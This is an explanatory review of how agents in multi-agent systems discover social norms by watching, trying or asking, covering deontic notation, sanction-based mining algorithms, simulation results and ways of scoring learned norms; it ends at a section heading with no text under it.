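# How agents discover social norms in multi-agent systems: observatory, experiential and communicative methods

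## What must a newcomer find out to know a society's norms?

A multi-agent system is a collection of programs, or agents, that act in a shared environment, each with its own goals. In many such systems, the agents expect certain behaviour from one another and react when they do not get it. Researchers call these expectations social norms. Working out which norms hold in a group is called norm identification (also norm detection, recognition or mining). It matters most in open multi-agent systems, where agents from different developers can join and leave at any time, because a newcomer has to fit in with a group whose norms it did not help form.

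A software agent that enters a restaurant in a virtual world as a customer may know which actions are possible (arrive, order, eat, pay, tip and depart) but not whether customers there pay before or after the meal, or whether they must tip. Experience from elsewhere may mislead it, since customers are expected to tip in the United States but not in New Zealand. If the agent gets this wrong, the waiter may shout at it. Shouting here is a sanction, a reaction that punishes an agent for something it did or failed to do. To avoid sanctions, the agent can watch other customers, try actions and see what follows, or ask someone who knows. The methods in this field fall roughly into these three groups.

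### Why nobody can simply hand over the rules

*Norm mining, identification, and detection* (Alcaraz, Mualla and colleagues, 2026), a review of 35 studies, gives several reasons why handing a newcomer a list of rules fails. Some norms exist only in what agents do and are not written down. Norms also change over time, so a list goes out of date. In a large and changing environment, there are too many norms for a designer to specify by hand. *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems* (Mahmoud, Ahmad and colleagues, 2014) treats the lack of such a list as the defining feature of an open normative community, and adds that agents in such settings move freely between communities. An agent therefore faces the same problem each time it joins a new community.

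Even a complete and current list of norms might not be enough, because the newcomer may interpret its terms differently. Mahmoud and colleagues repeat an example of a park that forbids vehicles and treats bicycles as vehicles. The ban is a regulative norm, which specifies what agents must or must not do. The rule about bicycles is a constitutive norm, which defines what counts as what. A visitor who knows only the ban might cycle into the park. Similarly, Alcaraz and colleagues point out that methods that extract norms from messages usually depend on the language the agents use, so they may need to be redesigned or retrained for a new community.

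*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that places an agent driven by a language model in a simulated café, shop or similar layout, where a hidden norm governs everyone. Its 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so that a model cannot succeed by recalling familiar etiquette. Some depend only on where an agent steps, while others depend on the turn number, the shape of a queue, or the social group marked by an agent's shirt colour. The newcomer therefore has to discover both the relevant behaviour and the circumstances in which it matters.

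### Norms, conventions and habits

Many of the regular behaviours a newcomer sees are not norms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) gives the example that most people brush their teeth in the morning but would do so whether or not others did. It uses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's distinction between empirical expectations (others will do this) and normative expectations (others think one ought to do it). People who comply with a social norm have both expectations, and prefer to conform because of them.

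A norm is a behaviour that members of a group expect of one another in a given situation, usually backed by approval or disapproval. A convention, such as driving on one side of the road, also rests on shared expectations, but it needs no punishment because each agent benefits from doing what the others do. Villatoro, in *A Taxonomy of Social Norms*, contrasts conventions with "essential norms", which restrain agents who would gain by deviating.

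Villatoro's collective action game shows why some norms need enforcement. In the game, *V* is the value of a common good, *c* is the cost to one individual of contributing, and *p* is the share of the good that this individual produces. If everyone else contributes, the individual gets *V* − *c* by contributing and *V*(1 − *p*) by holding back. The individual therefore does better by holding back whenever the cost of contributing exceeds what the contribution returns to the contributor (*c* > *pV*). A sanction of size *s* removes this temptation only if *s* > *c* − *pV*. By contrast, a driver has no such temptation to keep right when everyone else keeps left.

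Elster (1989), in *Social Norms and Economic Theory*, further distinguishes norms by who enforces them. Specialists enforce legal norms, and would lose their jobs if they did not. Ordinary members of the community enforce social norms, and not always out of self-interest. People impose private norms on themselves to overcome weakness of will, and guilt and anxiety sustain these norms without other people's approval. Breaking a habit, by contrast, brings no guilt. Elster also argues that many social norms benefit nobody. If so, a newcomer cannot reliably deduce the norms from what would be useful.

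Multi-agent researchers similarly distinguish a personal norm, which one agent holds for itself, from a group norm, which the group shares.

| | Do others expect it? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Group norm | Yes | Disapproval or punishment by other members |
| Convention | Yes | Failed coordination; no punishment needed |
| Personal norm | Not necessarily | Guilt or self-blame |
| Habit | No | Nothing |

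A newcomer cannot observe either column directly. A customer who tips at every meal may be following a house rule or a private principle, and the tips look the same either way. Alcaraz and colleagues conclude that repetition cannot show which it is, especially when the learner sees only a few agents, and that the learner needs evidence of enforcement or of shared expectation. A norm can also be in force where the behaviour it requires is rarely seen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who went out alone so that they would not be obliged to share their catch. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found very few, even though the hunters were hiding because of the sharing norm.

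A norm can also be partly established. The political scientist Robert Axelrod's definition, which Villatoro quotes, makes the existence of a norm a matter of degree. It depends on how regularly people follow the behaviour and how often visible deviations bring punishment. A learner therefore has to estimate both of these frequencies.

### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

To reason about a norm, an agent needs it in some explicit form. Most work in the field borrows from deontic logic, the logic of what agents must, must not and may do. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, sets out the usual notation: **O***p* for an obligation to bring about *p*, **F***p* for a prohibition and **P***p* for a permission. Each can be defined through the others:

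- **F***p* ↔ **O**¬*p* (forbidding something is the same as requiring its absence)
- **P***p* ↔ ¬**O**¬*p* (something is permissible if there is no obligation to avoid it)

A vertical bar adds a condition, so **O**(*p* | *q*) means that *p* is obligatory if *q* holds. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) gives these elements separate slots for the modality, the condition and the action. With the condition first, the tipping norm becomes:

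⟨ ate(*x*) ∧ served(*w*, *x*), **O**, tip(*x*, *w*) ⟩

In words, customer *x* must tip waiter *w* if *x* has eaten and *w* served the meal. In practice the norm also needs a deadline, here the customer's departure, because without one nobody could ever say that the customer had failed to tip. The norm may also have exceptions. For example, a restaurant may have the permission **P**(¬tip | service charge), which applies when the bill includes a service charge. Alcaraz calls the obligation "defeated" in that case, so a customer who leaves no tip commits no violation. A newcomer that has learned the obligation but not the exception will tip unnecessarily.

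An agent that learns from sanctions can identify prohibitions more easily than obligations, even though **F***p* is equivalent to **O**¬*p*. Suppose a park warden shouts at a visitor who has just dropped litter. The offending event is somewhere in the sequence that the observer recorded, so there are few candidates. Now suppose a waiter shouts at a customer who arrived, ordered, ate, paid and departed without tipping. The sanction was caused by an event missing from the sequence, and the tip is only one of many things the customer didn't do. In a toy restaurant with six possible actions, only the tip is missing. With two hundred possible actions and five observed, there are 195 omissions to consider, before counting combinations or the order of events. An algorithm designed for the tipping case has to mine many such sequences to find the event whose absence led to the sanction.

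If nobody misbehaves, the advantage reverses and obligations become easier to detect than prohibitions. In a restaurant where every customer tips, a newcomer can see people meeting the obligation at each table, but a prohibition that everyone respects gives the newcomer nothing to observe. Alcaraz and colleagues hold that, without enforcement, behaviour fundamentally underdetermines which actions are prohibited, because an action may be rare only because nobody has any use for it.

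### Identification, emergence and synthesis

The newcomer's problem assumes that the society already has norms, unlike two related lines of research. Research on norm emergence, surveyed in *A systematic review of norm emergence in multi-agent systems* (Cordova, Taverner and colleagues, 2024), examines how a population comes to have a norm at all, for instance when agents that started with different behaviours settle on one through repeated interaction. In norm synthesis, a person or a program computes a set of norms that will make the system run well, such as traffic rules that prevent collisions without restricting drivers more than necessary.

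Norm identification, emergence and synthesis have different standards of success. An identified norm is correct if the group holds it. Emergence succeeds if enough of the population converges on the same norm, whichever norm that is. Designers judge a synthesised norm by what it does for the system, because there is no existing norm for it to match.

The literature nonetheless mixes them, partly because its vocabulary is loose. Villatoro found multi-agent authors using "social norm", "social law" and "convention" interchangeably. Describing norms through a life cycle adds to the confusion because, as *Modelling norm dynamics in multi-agent systems* explains, the life cycle covers how norms come about, spread and change together. The review by Alcaraz and colleagues counts several synthesis papers among its 35 studies of identification.

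A better reason is that identifying a norm and synthesising one can require the same computation. Alcaraz cites a result by Dell'Anna and colleagues on synthesising a conditional norm that correctly sorts a set of recorded behaviours into acceptable and unacceptable. The problem is NP-complete, meaning as hard as any problem whose solutions can be checked quickly. An agent trying to identify a norm from sanctions faces much the same search, except that the labels come from the society and not from a designer. In practice, norm discovery also overlaps with norm emergence, because learners can influence the norms they are trying to learn. Alcaraz and colleagues warn that if many newcomers with similar learning methods arrive over time, they may adapt to one another's early behaviour and slow the discovery of new norms.

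### Naming the norm or complying with it

Successfully identifying a norm can mean stating it correctly or merely behaving as it requires, and a newcomer can do either without the other.

Researchers who score an agent's statement of the norms usually compare the learned norms with the true ones. Precision is the share of learned norms that are real, and recall is the share of real norms that the agent learned. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024) applies these measures to a learner that accepts a norm once its probability reaches 0.95. Recall rose as the learner watched for longer, but precision was low in most cases because the learner accepted norms that nobody held. Some of these errors were less serious than the score implies, because several candidate rules entailed others and the learner could accept a rule that added no new requirement.

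Other mistakes are harmless because they rule out only what a compliant agent couldn't do anyway. In *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (2020), agents travel through a simulated road network while a learner infers which places are off limits. If a real prohibition blocks the only route to a place, nobody goes there, and the learner may wrongly conclude that the place itself is forbidden. This mistake doesn't change where a compliant agent can go.

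To capture what matters in such cases, one can apply precision and recall to behaviour. Let *T* be the set of behaviours that comply with the true norms, and *L* the set that complies with the norms the agent has learned. Then:

- precision = |*L* ∩ *T*| / |*L*|, the share of behaviours the agent considers acceptable that really are
- recall = |*L* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|, the share of really acceptable behaviours that the agent considers acceptable

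Low precision means that the agent will break norms. Low recall means that it is needlessly cautious.

The two ways of scoring can rank agents in opposite orders. Suppose a restaurant customer chooses whether to pay, to tip and to take a photograph, which gives eight possible behaviours. The restaurant requires payment and a tip but has no rule about photographs, so two of the eight comply. An agent that has learned only the duty to pay holds no false norms, but it accepts four behaviours, so its behavioural precision is 2/4 and it will often leave without tipping. Another agent has learned both duties but wrongly believes that photographs are banned. One of its three norms is false, yet its behavioural precision is perfect. The false norm only stops it from taking photographs, which lowers its behavioural recall to 1/2.

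An agent that does nothing will comply with most prohibitions, so Li and colleagues count an episode in NormGym as a joint success only if the newcomer completes its task and commits no violation. Another language model separately judges the newcomer's stated belief about the norm. In the test episodes, the shortest route always breaks the norm, so a planner that ignores norms completes every task but has a joint success rate of zero. On layouts the newcomers had already explored, the best model tested, Claude Opus 5, achieved 95.7% task success but only 55.3% joint success. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 44.0% joint success, which rose to 90.7% when the experimenters told it the norm. Most of its failures therefore came from not discovering the norm, although it still failed in about one episode in eleven after being told.

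## How are the methods divided into three families, and how clean is the division?

Savarimuthu (2011), in *Norm Learning in Multi-agent Societies*, borrowed the division of methods into watching, trying and asking from Mohamed Hamada's research on teaching computing students. Hamada describes active learners as people who do, observe and communicate instead of just listening.

Savarimuthu illustrates the three families with a park that has a norm against littering. An agent can learn the norm by littering and being punished by others, by watching others punish another agent for littering, or by asking another agent what the park's norms are.

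At this stage, a single model could combine the three kinds of learning. In a table of 13 models from 1992 to 2010, Savarimuthu marks which kinds each model uses, and six use more than one. The three kinds can also share an algorithm. In a small driving simulation in the same paper, agents apply one learning formula to what they experience, what they see and what others report. The 2013 chapter *(Social) Norms and Agent-Based Simulation* repeats the division and lists the neglect of all three together as a limitation of simulation research.

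Nir Oren and Felipe Meneguzzi turned the checklist into categories of technique in *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition*. Alcaraz and colleagues named the categories observatory, experiential and communicative in their 2026 review. They credit Oren and Meneguzzi with the division, although they also cite Savarimuthu's paper as the only earlier survey they know of.

### The claimed trade-offs

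Alcaraz and colleagues attach strengths and weaknesses to each family:

- Observatory methods are safe, because the learner does not experiment, but they may miss prohibitions when everyone complies.
- Experiential methods are typically efficient and fairly simple to implement, but the learner breaks norms several times before it finds the right behaviour.
- Communicative methods are relatively safe but the hardest to build. Agents from different developers need a protocol that all of them can use and that can also express norms nobody has thought of yet.

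The reviewers give no measurements for these claims, so they are best treated as hypotheses. Some also need qualifying. In his thesis, Alcaraz calls observatory methods "safer" rather than "safe", which is more accurate because a learner breaks no norm while watching but may violate a prohibition it missed as soon as it starts to act.

Savarimuthu disagrees that trial and error is efficient, arguing that an agent with many possible actions cannot try them all to see which ones bring a sanction. This objection is compatible with the efficiency claim if the claim covers only norms that produce feedback. Alcaraz and colleagues limit the claim this way elsewhere in the review, and add that a learner cannot infer a norm it never triggers.

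According to Savarimuthu, communication alone may be enough to discover norms where an organisation prescribes them or where nobody lies. A newcomer to an open system cannot count on either condition, and it may violate a norm if it acts on a false answer.

Experiential methods also have an advantage that the short list leaves out. Alcaraz and colleagues point out elsewhere that these methods work even when the learner is the only agent present, if the environment itself signals violations. A driver on an empty road with speed cameras has nobody to watch or ask, but can still discover the speed limit.

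### How good is the evidence in the 2026 review?

Alcaraz and colleagues searched IEEE Xplore, the ACM Digital Library and Google Scholar for work published from 2009 to 2024, and collected 80 papers. At least two reviewers screened each paper, and a third settled disagreements over 14 of them. The team excluded 24 papers based on the title and abstract and another 21 after reading the full text, which left 35.

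A large majority of the 35 papers deal with agents, and most of those rely on observation. The reviewers suggest this is because learning by trial and error involves violations that harm others besides the learner, and communication requires protocols that are hard to design.

The preference for observation is probably real, but the search may exaggerate it. The keywords included "norm identification", "norm mining", "norm detection" and "norm discovery", but not "norm learning", "norm recognition" or "norm emergence". Researchers who use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, often describe their subject as emergence or learning, so the search could have missed many experiential methods. It also missed a well-known 2010 simulation of norm recognition from the EMIL (Emergence in the Loop) project.

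The review also has smaller problems. The reviewers say in one place that they stopped a search after 15 irrelevant titles in a row, and in another that they stopped after 10. They excluded preprints but kept two, including the Oren and Meneguzzi paper that they credit with the taxonomy. They also do not mention two later surveys of norm emergence, *Norm emergence in multiagent systems* by Morris-Martin, De Vos and Padget (2019) and one by Cordova and colleagues. The review is still the most direct overview of the field, but its counts describe only a sample of the literature.

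The experimental evidence is weak. Six of the 35 papers report no experimental results. Another 13 use toy examples, which the reviewers define as environments with few discrete states and actions and no real-world data. The remaining 16 use something more sophisticated, but this figure probably overstates how well the three families have been tested, because the reviewers note that papers outside multi-agent systems were often the ones tested on real data, such as contracts.

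### Norms mined from records and documents

Those papers belong to a second branch of the taxonomy, for methods that analyse data instead of taking part in a society. Alcaraz and colleagues divide it by the form of the data:

- **Structured data**, such as databases, already encode events as symbols, so a program can search them directly for patterns.
- **Semi-structured data**, such as laws and contracts, have a standard layout and recognisable keywords.
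- **Unstructured data**, such as forum discussions, require the program to work out first which events and duties the text describes.

None of the 35 papers used audio or video.

Some of this work has had reasonable results on real data. Avery and colleagues (2016) built Norms Miner, a tool that extracts norms from bug reports in open-source software projects. It classified norms with a precision of 0.73 and a recall of 0.74.

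The two branches are hard to separate because the reviewers define observatory methods to include those that study traces of agents' actions, and these traces are data. For example, Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2021) looked for international norms by analysing sequences of events between pairs of countries in GDELT, a database of world events. The use of a database suggests that the method belongs in the data branch. But if countries count as agents, the method is observatory, because the database records what agents did to one another.

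A newcomer inside a society has access to what happens near it, and can sometimes test a suspected norm or ask about it. A program that mines an archive may have far more records, but it cannot generate a new case to settle a doubt.

### How the definitions moved

The three families have kept roughly the same names since 2011, but what belongs in them has changed.

| | Savarimuthu | *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* | Alcaraz and colleagues |
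|---|---|---|---|
| Watching | Seeing others sanctioned; also copying what others do | Inferring norms from sanctions and rewards that others receive, before acting | Watching other agents, or studying traces of their actions |
| Trying | Learning from sanctions and rewards for one's own actions | Learning from sanctions and rewards for one's own actions | Trial and error, as in reinforcement learning |
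| Communicating | Asking a peer, or hearing from a leader | Asking for the norms in force, or being told them | Exchanging information with agents already integrated in the group |

The definition of observational learning changed the most. Oren and Meneguzzi define it as learning from the sanctions and rewards that others receive, but their own method does not fit this definition because it needs no sanctions. It compares the plans agents carried out with other plans that would have reached the same goals. They acknowledge the mismatch and still call the method observational. Copying the majority doesn't fit the definition either, although Savarimuthu counts imitation as observational learning. Alcaraz and colleagues resolved the problem by widening the definition to include learning from any observed behaviour.

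The wider definition puts methods that need opposite conditions into one family. Methods based on observing punishment can detect a norm only when somebody breaks it and gets caught. The basic version of Oren and Meneguzzi's method proposes a prohibition when agents keep avoiding an option that would have served their goals, so it is accurate only when nobody breaks a norm. The claim that observatory methods have difficulty detecting prohibitions when everyone complies is therefore fair for punishment-based methods, but much less so for Oren and Meneguzzi's.

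Communication has also had more than one meaning. In Savarimuthu's park, the newcomer asks what the norms are, but in the driving simulation it asks another agent what that agent did and what reward it got. The newcomer then still has to infer the norm from the other agent's experience. *Aspects of Active Norm Learning and the Effect of Lying*, a conference paper from the same year by Savarimuthu, Arulanandam and Purvis, uses both meanings. In its pseudocode, an agent asks which action is the norm, but in its description of the experiment, the agent asks about an action and its reward.

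The 2026 review has a similar problem classifying the act of asking. Besides building the taxonomy, Alcaraz and colleagues searched the 35 papers for answers to a set of questions, including how to identify norms by interacting with a society. Under this heading they discuss checking a suspected norm with a peer, then warn that interaction methods depend on sanctions and may lead agents to violate norms themselves. This is true of trial and error, but a newcomer who asks a peer whether tipping is expected has not broken any norm. In the taxonomy, that question would be communicative.

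The counts behind these questions therefore can't serve as counts of the families. In the version of the table in Alcaraz's thesis, 31 of the 35 papers have an entry under observing, 15 under interacting and 12 under communications, with many papers counted more than once. Six of the 31 under observing are there because they process text. The accompanying text presents the plan-recognition method as an example of observation, but the table lists it under communications, as natural language processing, and not under observing. The method borrows a parsing technique from language research but uses it to reconstruct plans from actions, and it reads no messages.

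### Cases that fit more than one family

Savarimuthu's table shows that methods can be hard to classify. It lists the 2010 EMIL simulation, by Andrighetto and colleagues, as using experience and observation but not communication. Yet the text of the same paper describes agents inferring norms from five types of message they exchange, and describes the EMIL architecture as having all three kinds of learning. In the conference paper's table, Savarimuthu and colleagues mark the EMIL project "yes" for all three.

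One possible explanation is that the EMIL agents receive messages during ordinary interaction, not as answers to a newcomer's question. But this doesn't explain the odd classification of Hoffmann's 2003 model, which contains "norm entrepreneurs", agents that think up a norm and recommend it to part of the population. Savarimuthu discusses the model under advice, but both tables mark it as observational and not communicative.

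An overheard rebuke is even harder to classify. Suppose a newcomer is waiting for a table when a waiter shouts at a departing customer, "You didn't leave a tip!" The customer learns from experience, while the newcomer learns by seeing someone else punished, which is observational under Savarimuthu's definition. But the waiter has also stated the norm in words, and a program would need to understand language to use them.

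Morris-Martin and colleagues describe work by Lotzmann and colleagues that models such remarks as "norm invocations", which an agent makes when another agent's action offends or satisfies it. An agent that receives a negative remark becomes less likely to repeat the action. Morris-Martin and colleagues therefore class these remarks as punishment, although they are also messages.

A sensible rule is to count the overheard rebuke as observation, because the newcomer neither acted nor took part in the exchange, and to note separately whether the rebuke states the norm. Whether it states the norm matters more to the newcomer, because if the rebuke mentions the tip, the newcomer doesn't have to work out which of the customer's omissions caused it.

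*Do agents dream of abiding by the rules* (2023) combines two families by design. It covers legal rules that are hard to write down exactly, such as the line between tax planning and tax avoidance. The framework explores possible behaviour in a simulation and gets human input through active learning, in which the program chooses which cases a person should judge. This machine-learning sense of the term is narrower than the one in Hamada's work.

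The exploration resembles trial and error, but it takes place in a simulation, so it breaks no real-world rules. The usual objection to experiential methods therefore applies only when the learner experiments on the society itself. The human judgements come from somebody who knows the rules, as in communicative methods. But the designer needs a realistic simulation and a person willing to answer questions.

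### Other ways to sort the methods

Savarimuthu's paper contains another classification, which sorts methods by the mechanism the learner uses:

- **Imitation.** The agent copies what most others do. Savarimuthu argues that these models capture conventions but not norms, because they include neither sanctions nor any general expectation about behaviour.
- **Machine learning.** The agent tries actions and keeps the one that pays best. It then treats this action as the norm, and cannot tell a norm from a profitable strategy.
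- **Data mining.** The agent stores what it has seen and searches the record for patterns. This becomes difficult if the group punishes offenders invisibly, for example by lowering their reputation scores.
- **Advice.** The agent consults a leader or role model. These models assume that the society has powerful agents whose authority everyone accepts.

The labels are uneven because the first three name techniques and the last names a source. They also overlap. Savarimuthu classifies a decision-tree learner as data mining, although decision trees are a standard machine-learning method. The list is still useful for building an agent because each mechanism has a known way of failing.

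It also separates imitation from observation mining, two methods that the observatory family combines. An imitator ends up behaving like the group but has no statement of the norm, whereas an agent that mines its observations can state the norm and then reason about exceptions or check it with a peer.

Morris-Martin and colleagues define a norm as behaviour that is common in a society, and ask how it spreads through the society rather than how a newcomer discovers it. Their four propagation mechanisms are a single normative advisor with knowledge of the whole society, role models spread through the population, learning from interaction, and punishment.

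These categories cut across the three families. Learning from interaction covers agents that adapt to the outcome of their own encounters, to another agent's actions, or to information about another agent's success. For a newcomer, these could be experience, observation and communication respectively. Morris-Martin and colleagues also group a model by Balaraman and Singh with the normative advisors, although a newcomer in it would be learning by observation. Team members see whether their leader complies with a norm, but the leader never announces it.

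This classification is useful to a designer who wants to establish a norm and must decide whether to appoint one authority, plant influential agents or rely on punishment. It is less useful to an agent that has just arrived, because it does not separate what the agent can learn by watching from what it must learn by taking risks or asking.

The three families do not specify how much each agent can see, but Morris-Martin and colleagues record this separately in the same survey. An agent may see nothing, only its own history, some or all information about its neighbours, or information about the entire population. Two observatory methods may differ greatly in this respect. For example, a method that needs records from every table in a restaurant is of little use to a customer who can see only the next table.

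## How can an agent learn a norm by seeing others punished?

A newcomer that sees a waiter shout at a departing customer learns that there was an offence, but not what it was. *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2010) treats identifying the offence as a data-mining problem. An agent records what the agents around it do, and when it sees a sanction, it searches the preceding events for a pattern. The team adapted the method to obligations later that year and published a revised version for prohibitions, *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies*, in 2013.

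### Mining the events before a sanction

The agent stores each event as a time, an action and the agents involved. For example, happens(2, litter(A)) means that agent A littered at time 2. The agent keeps these records only for a limited period, called the history length. The researchers assume that the agent can already recognise actions that signal disapproval, such as yelling or shaking one's head. It classifies all of these as sanctions.

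Suppose agent A eats in a park, drops litter and walks on, and agent B then sanctions A by shaking its head. An onlooker extracts the last few events involving A and B before the sanction. This extract is called an event episode, and the number of events in it is the window size. With a window size of three, the episode is eat, litter, move.

A single episode doesn't show which of the three actions provoked B, so the agent collects many episodes and applies association rule mining, a family of techniques for finding items that tend to occur together in a database. A supermarket might use it to discover that 80% of customers who buy nappies also buy beer. The agent uses it to find sequences of actions that often precede a sanction. If a sequence appears in at least a minimum share of the episodes, called the identification threshold, it becomes a candidate norm, meaning the agent suspects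 that the group prohibits it.

The 2013 paper includes a worked example with ten episodes, each three events long:

| Sequence before the sanction | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| eat | 100% |
| litter | 100% |
| move | 40% |
| eat, litter | 100% |
| litter, eat | 50% |
| eat, eat | 10% |
| litter, litter | 0% |
| eat, litter, eat | 30% |
| litter, eat, litter | 20% |

With a threshold of 50%, four sequences become candidates: eating, littering, eating and then littering, and littering and then eating. A threshold of 100% removes only the last of these. Moving alone falls below the threshold, so the algorithm does not test any longer sequence that includes it. This saves a lot of computation, because with a window of three, 3 possible actions allow 39 sequences and 24 allow 14,424. The researchers got consistent results with 8, 16 and 24 kinds of event, although they warn that the computation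 grows.

The order of events matters because a group may accept two actions in one order but not the other. In a restaurant that takes payment in advance, a customer who eats before paying breaks the norm, even though everyone else also eats and pays. Repetition matters too. A park might tolerate one dropped wrapper but punish the second, and an auction house might bar a bidder who has won three similar items in a row from bidding for a fourth.

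Apriori, a standard algorithm for mining association rules, ignores the order of events. WINEPI, which finds frequent episodes in a sequence of events, takes order into account but does not generate sequences that repeat an event. Savarimuthu and colleagues changed how WINEPI builds longer sequences from shorter ones, so that it also produces repeated sequences such as "eat, eat" and "litter, litter".

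### Why innocent actions become suspects

The researchers tested the method in a simulated park with 100 agents: 50 that never littered, 46 that did, and four that did not litter and sometimes punished those who did. With a threshold of 100%, one agent identified three candidate norms: eating, littering, and eating followed by littering, even though no agent objected to eating. Lower thresholds added more false candidates, bringing the total to five at 50% and seven at 25%.

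The algorithm for prohibitions lists eating as a candidate because it measures the share of sanctions that an action precedes, when the agent needs to know how often the action leads to a sanction. Suppose 100 visitors eat, 40 of them then litter, and the punishers catch ten. Eating and littering each precede all ten sanctions, so both score 100%. But a quarter of the visitors who litter are sanctioned, while none of those who only eat are. The algorithm can't detect this difference because it uses only episodes that end in a sanction, so the agent has to ask a peer which candidate is the real norm.

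The 2010 version also had a pruning step that discarded very common events, such as walking, before the mining began. This reduces the number of candidates, but it would miss a prohibition that most visitors ignored. The 2013 version leaves the step out.

A stricter threshold does not reliably help either. In one run from the 2010 paper, littering appeared in only half of the episodes, so a 100% threshold removed it and left eating as the only candidate.

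### Working out what a customer failed to do

The algorithm for obligations does use the episodes in which nobody was punished, because only they can show what the punished customers left out.

Suppose a customer orders, eats, pays and departs, and the waiter then yells. The observing agent places this episode in a list of sanctioned episodes and puts episodes without a sanction in a second list. It then proceeds as follows:

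1. It mines the sanctioned episodes for common sequences. In the researchers' example, with a threshold of 100%, these are "pay", "depart" and "pay, depart".
2. It takes one of these sequences, here "pay, depart", and looks for unsanctioned episodes that contain it, allowing other events in between. Two of the six unsanctioned episodes qualify.
3. It mines those two episodes for longer sequences that contain "pay, depart", using a second threshold. At 100%, it finds "pay, tip, depart" and "eat, pay, tip, depart".

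The customers who escaped punishment did everything the punished customers did, but they also tipped. The agent therefore suspects that tipping is obligatory after paying, **O**(tip | pay), or after eating and paying, **O**(tip | eat ∧ pay). It infers when to tip from the other steps in the sequence.

The comparison depends on tipping being the only consistent difference between the two groups. If every customer who tipped also thanked the waiter, thanking would also be a candidate norm.

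A newcomer usually doesn't know whether an agent was punished for an action or an omission. If the newcomer applied the algorithm for prohibitions to the restaurant, it might conclude that paying is forbidden, since every punished customer had paid. The 2013 paper therefore suggests looking for obligations first and prohibitions second, but leaves combining the two searches to future work.

### What the restaurant simulation found

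The researchers simulated a restaurant on a 50 by 50 grid with 50 agents: 25 customers who tipped, 21 who did not, and four waiters who punished some of the non-tippers. The simulation had eight kinds of event, including the sanction.

Agents identified the tipping norm faster when they could see further and when they kept a longer history, because both provided more evidence. The researchers varied visibility from 5 to 25 cells and history length from 5 to 50. They also let agents adjust their history length, extending it after a failed search and shortening it after a success. An agent with a fixed history length of 5 needed 99 rounds of inference to find the norm, while an agent that could adjust its history needed 28. At longer starting lengths, the adjustment made little difference.

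Lowering the thresholds greatly increased the number of candidate norms. With both thresholds at 100%, the agent generated nine. Lowering either one to 50% raised the number to 35 or 37, and lowering both raised it to 57. A low threshold therefore requires more computation and leaves more candidates to check.

The clearest results concern window size. Over 20 rounds of inference, the researchers recorded how often tipping was the only candidate:

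| Window size | Tipping was the only candidate | Candidates per round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | About 4 |
| 2 | 30% | More than 2 |
| 3 | 55% | Fewer than 2 |
| 5 | 85% | 1 |

With a window of one event, the agent missed the tipping norm in 30% of rounds. Increasing the window from five to ten didn't help further, because at most five events (arriving, ordering, eating, paying and departing) could precede a sanction in this restaurant. A designer who didn't know the length of a typical visit would have to find a suitable window by trial and error.

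These figures are the best evidence of how well mining works on its own, because the researchers counted the candidates before the agent checked them with anyone. The results on visibility and history reflect both mining and asking, so they do not show how well an agent would do only by watching.

### When the punishers stop or move away

Agents in these simulations regularly recheck their norms and delete any they can no longer find evidence for. In one restaurant run, the waiters stopped punishing at iteration 300 and resumed at 600. Agents started to lose the norm around iteration 400, and by 500 none held it. Some had identified it again by iteration 700, and all had by 850.

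The researchers present this as successful adaptation, which it is if the norm lapsed when the punishment stopped. But punishment can also stop because everyone complies. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* acknowledges that an agent may delete a norm that the others still hold. The agent may then break the norm and be sanctioned before it relearns it. In the restaurant, full recovery took about 250 iterations after the waiters resumed punishing.

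A second park simulation had 50 agents in four societies. Four punishers moved between the societies, two objecting to littering and two to eating. In one society, the last punisher left around iteration 463, and both norms had disappeared by iteration 560, partly because agents deleted them and partly because agents who knew them moved away and newcomers took their place.

An agent travelling between two of the societies identified different norms as it moved. When it entered a society that punished both littering and eating, it found the norm against littering first, because the punishers reacted to 25% of littering but only 5% of eating. An onlooker will therefore tend to discover rarely enforced norms late, even if the group takes them seriously.

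Agents identify local norms more often when they remember the norms of places they have left. On average, 77% of agents with this memory had identified the local norm, compared with 47% of those without it. A returning agent could immediately ask whether the old norm still held. The benefit depended on punishers staying in one place, and it would shrink if norms changed or agents rarely returned.

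To test whether identifying norms was useful to the agents, the researchers also let litterers and non-litterers choose between a society with punishers and one without. Over time the two groups separated, which took about 100 fewer iterations when agents inferred norms than when they relied only on how well they had fared in each society.

### Where the method fails

To learn a norm this way, an agent must already be able to recognise a sanction. For example, when a driver honks, the agent must tell whether the driver is scolding someone or warning of danger. The researchers admit that this is difficult and assume that another module does it, perhaps by reading facial expressions or chat messages.

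*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) defines a sanction as information from others that changes which behaviour an agent is most likely to produce next, instead of listing the signals that count as sanctions. A sanction influences bystanders and anyone who hears about it through gossip, as well as the offender. This definition suits an agent driven by a language model, for which a rebuke is more text to take into account. But the agent still has to interpret the text as disapproval, so the definition alone does not solve the problem of recognising a sanction.

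To learn a norm from a sanction, the agent must have seen the offence and still have a record of it. A speeding fine may arrive two days after the driver broke the limit, and an onlooker may have discarded the record by then or never have seen the driving. The 2013 paper suggests storing only key events, so that the same memory covers a longer period. This may help, but the agent would have to know which events were important before it knew the norm. A longer record would also contain more possible causes for each sanction.

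Some groups punish invisibly or not at all. The researchers acknowledge that an onlooker may not detect a loss of reputation, but reply, without giving evidence, that breaking most social norms brings immediate sanctions. Their method is best suited to settings where people complain openly, such as a game with public chat.

*A sanction may not reflect a group norm.* Savarimuthu and colleagues mention a rogue agent that punishes at random, and suggest that an onlooker could ask punishers for their reasons. A consistent punisher is a harder case, because its sanctions form a stable pattern. In the park simulations, punishers enforce personal norms, and one consistent punisher is enough for others to infer a group norm. The algorithm counts sanctions but not how many different agents impose them. Counting the punishers would help to distinguish a shared expectation from one agent's private rule.

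### Learning from what goes unpunished

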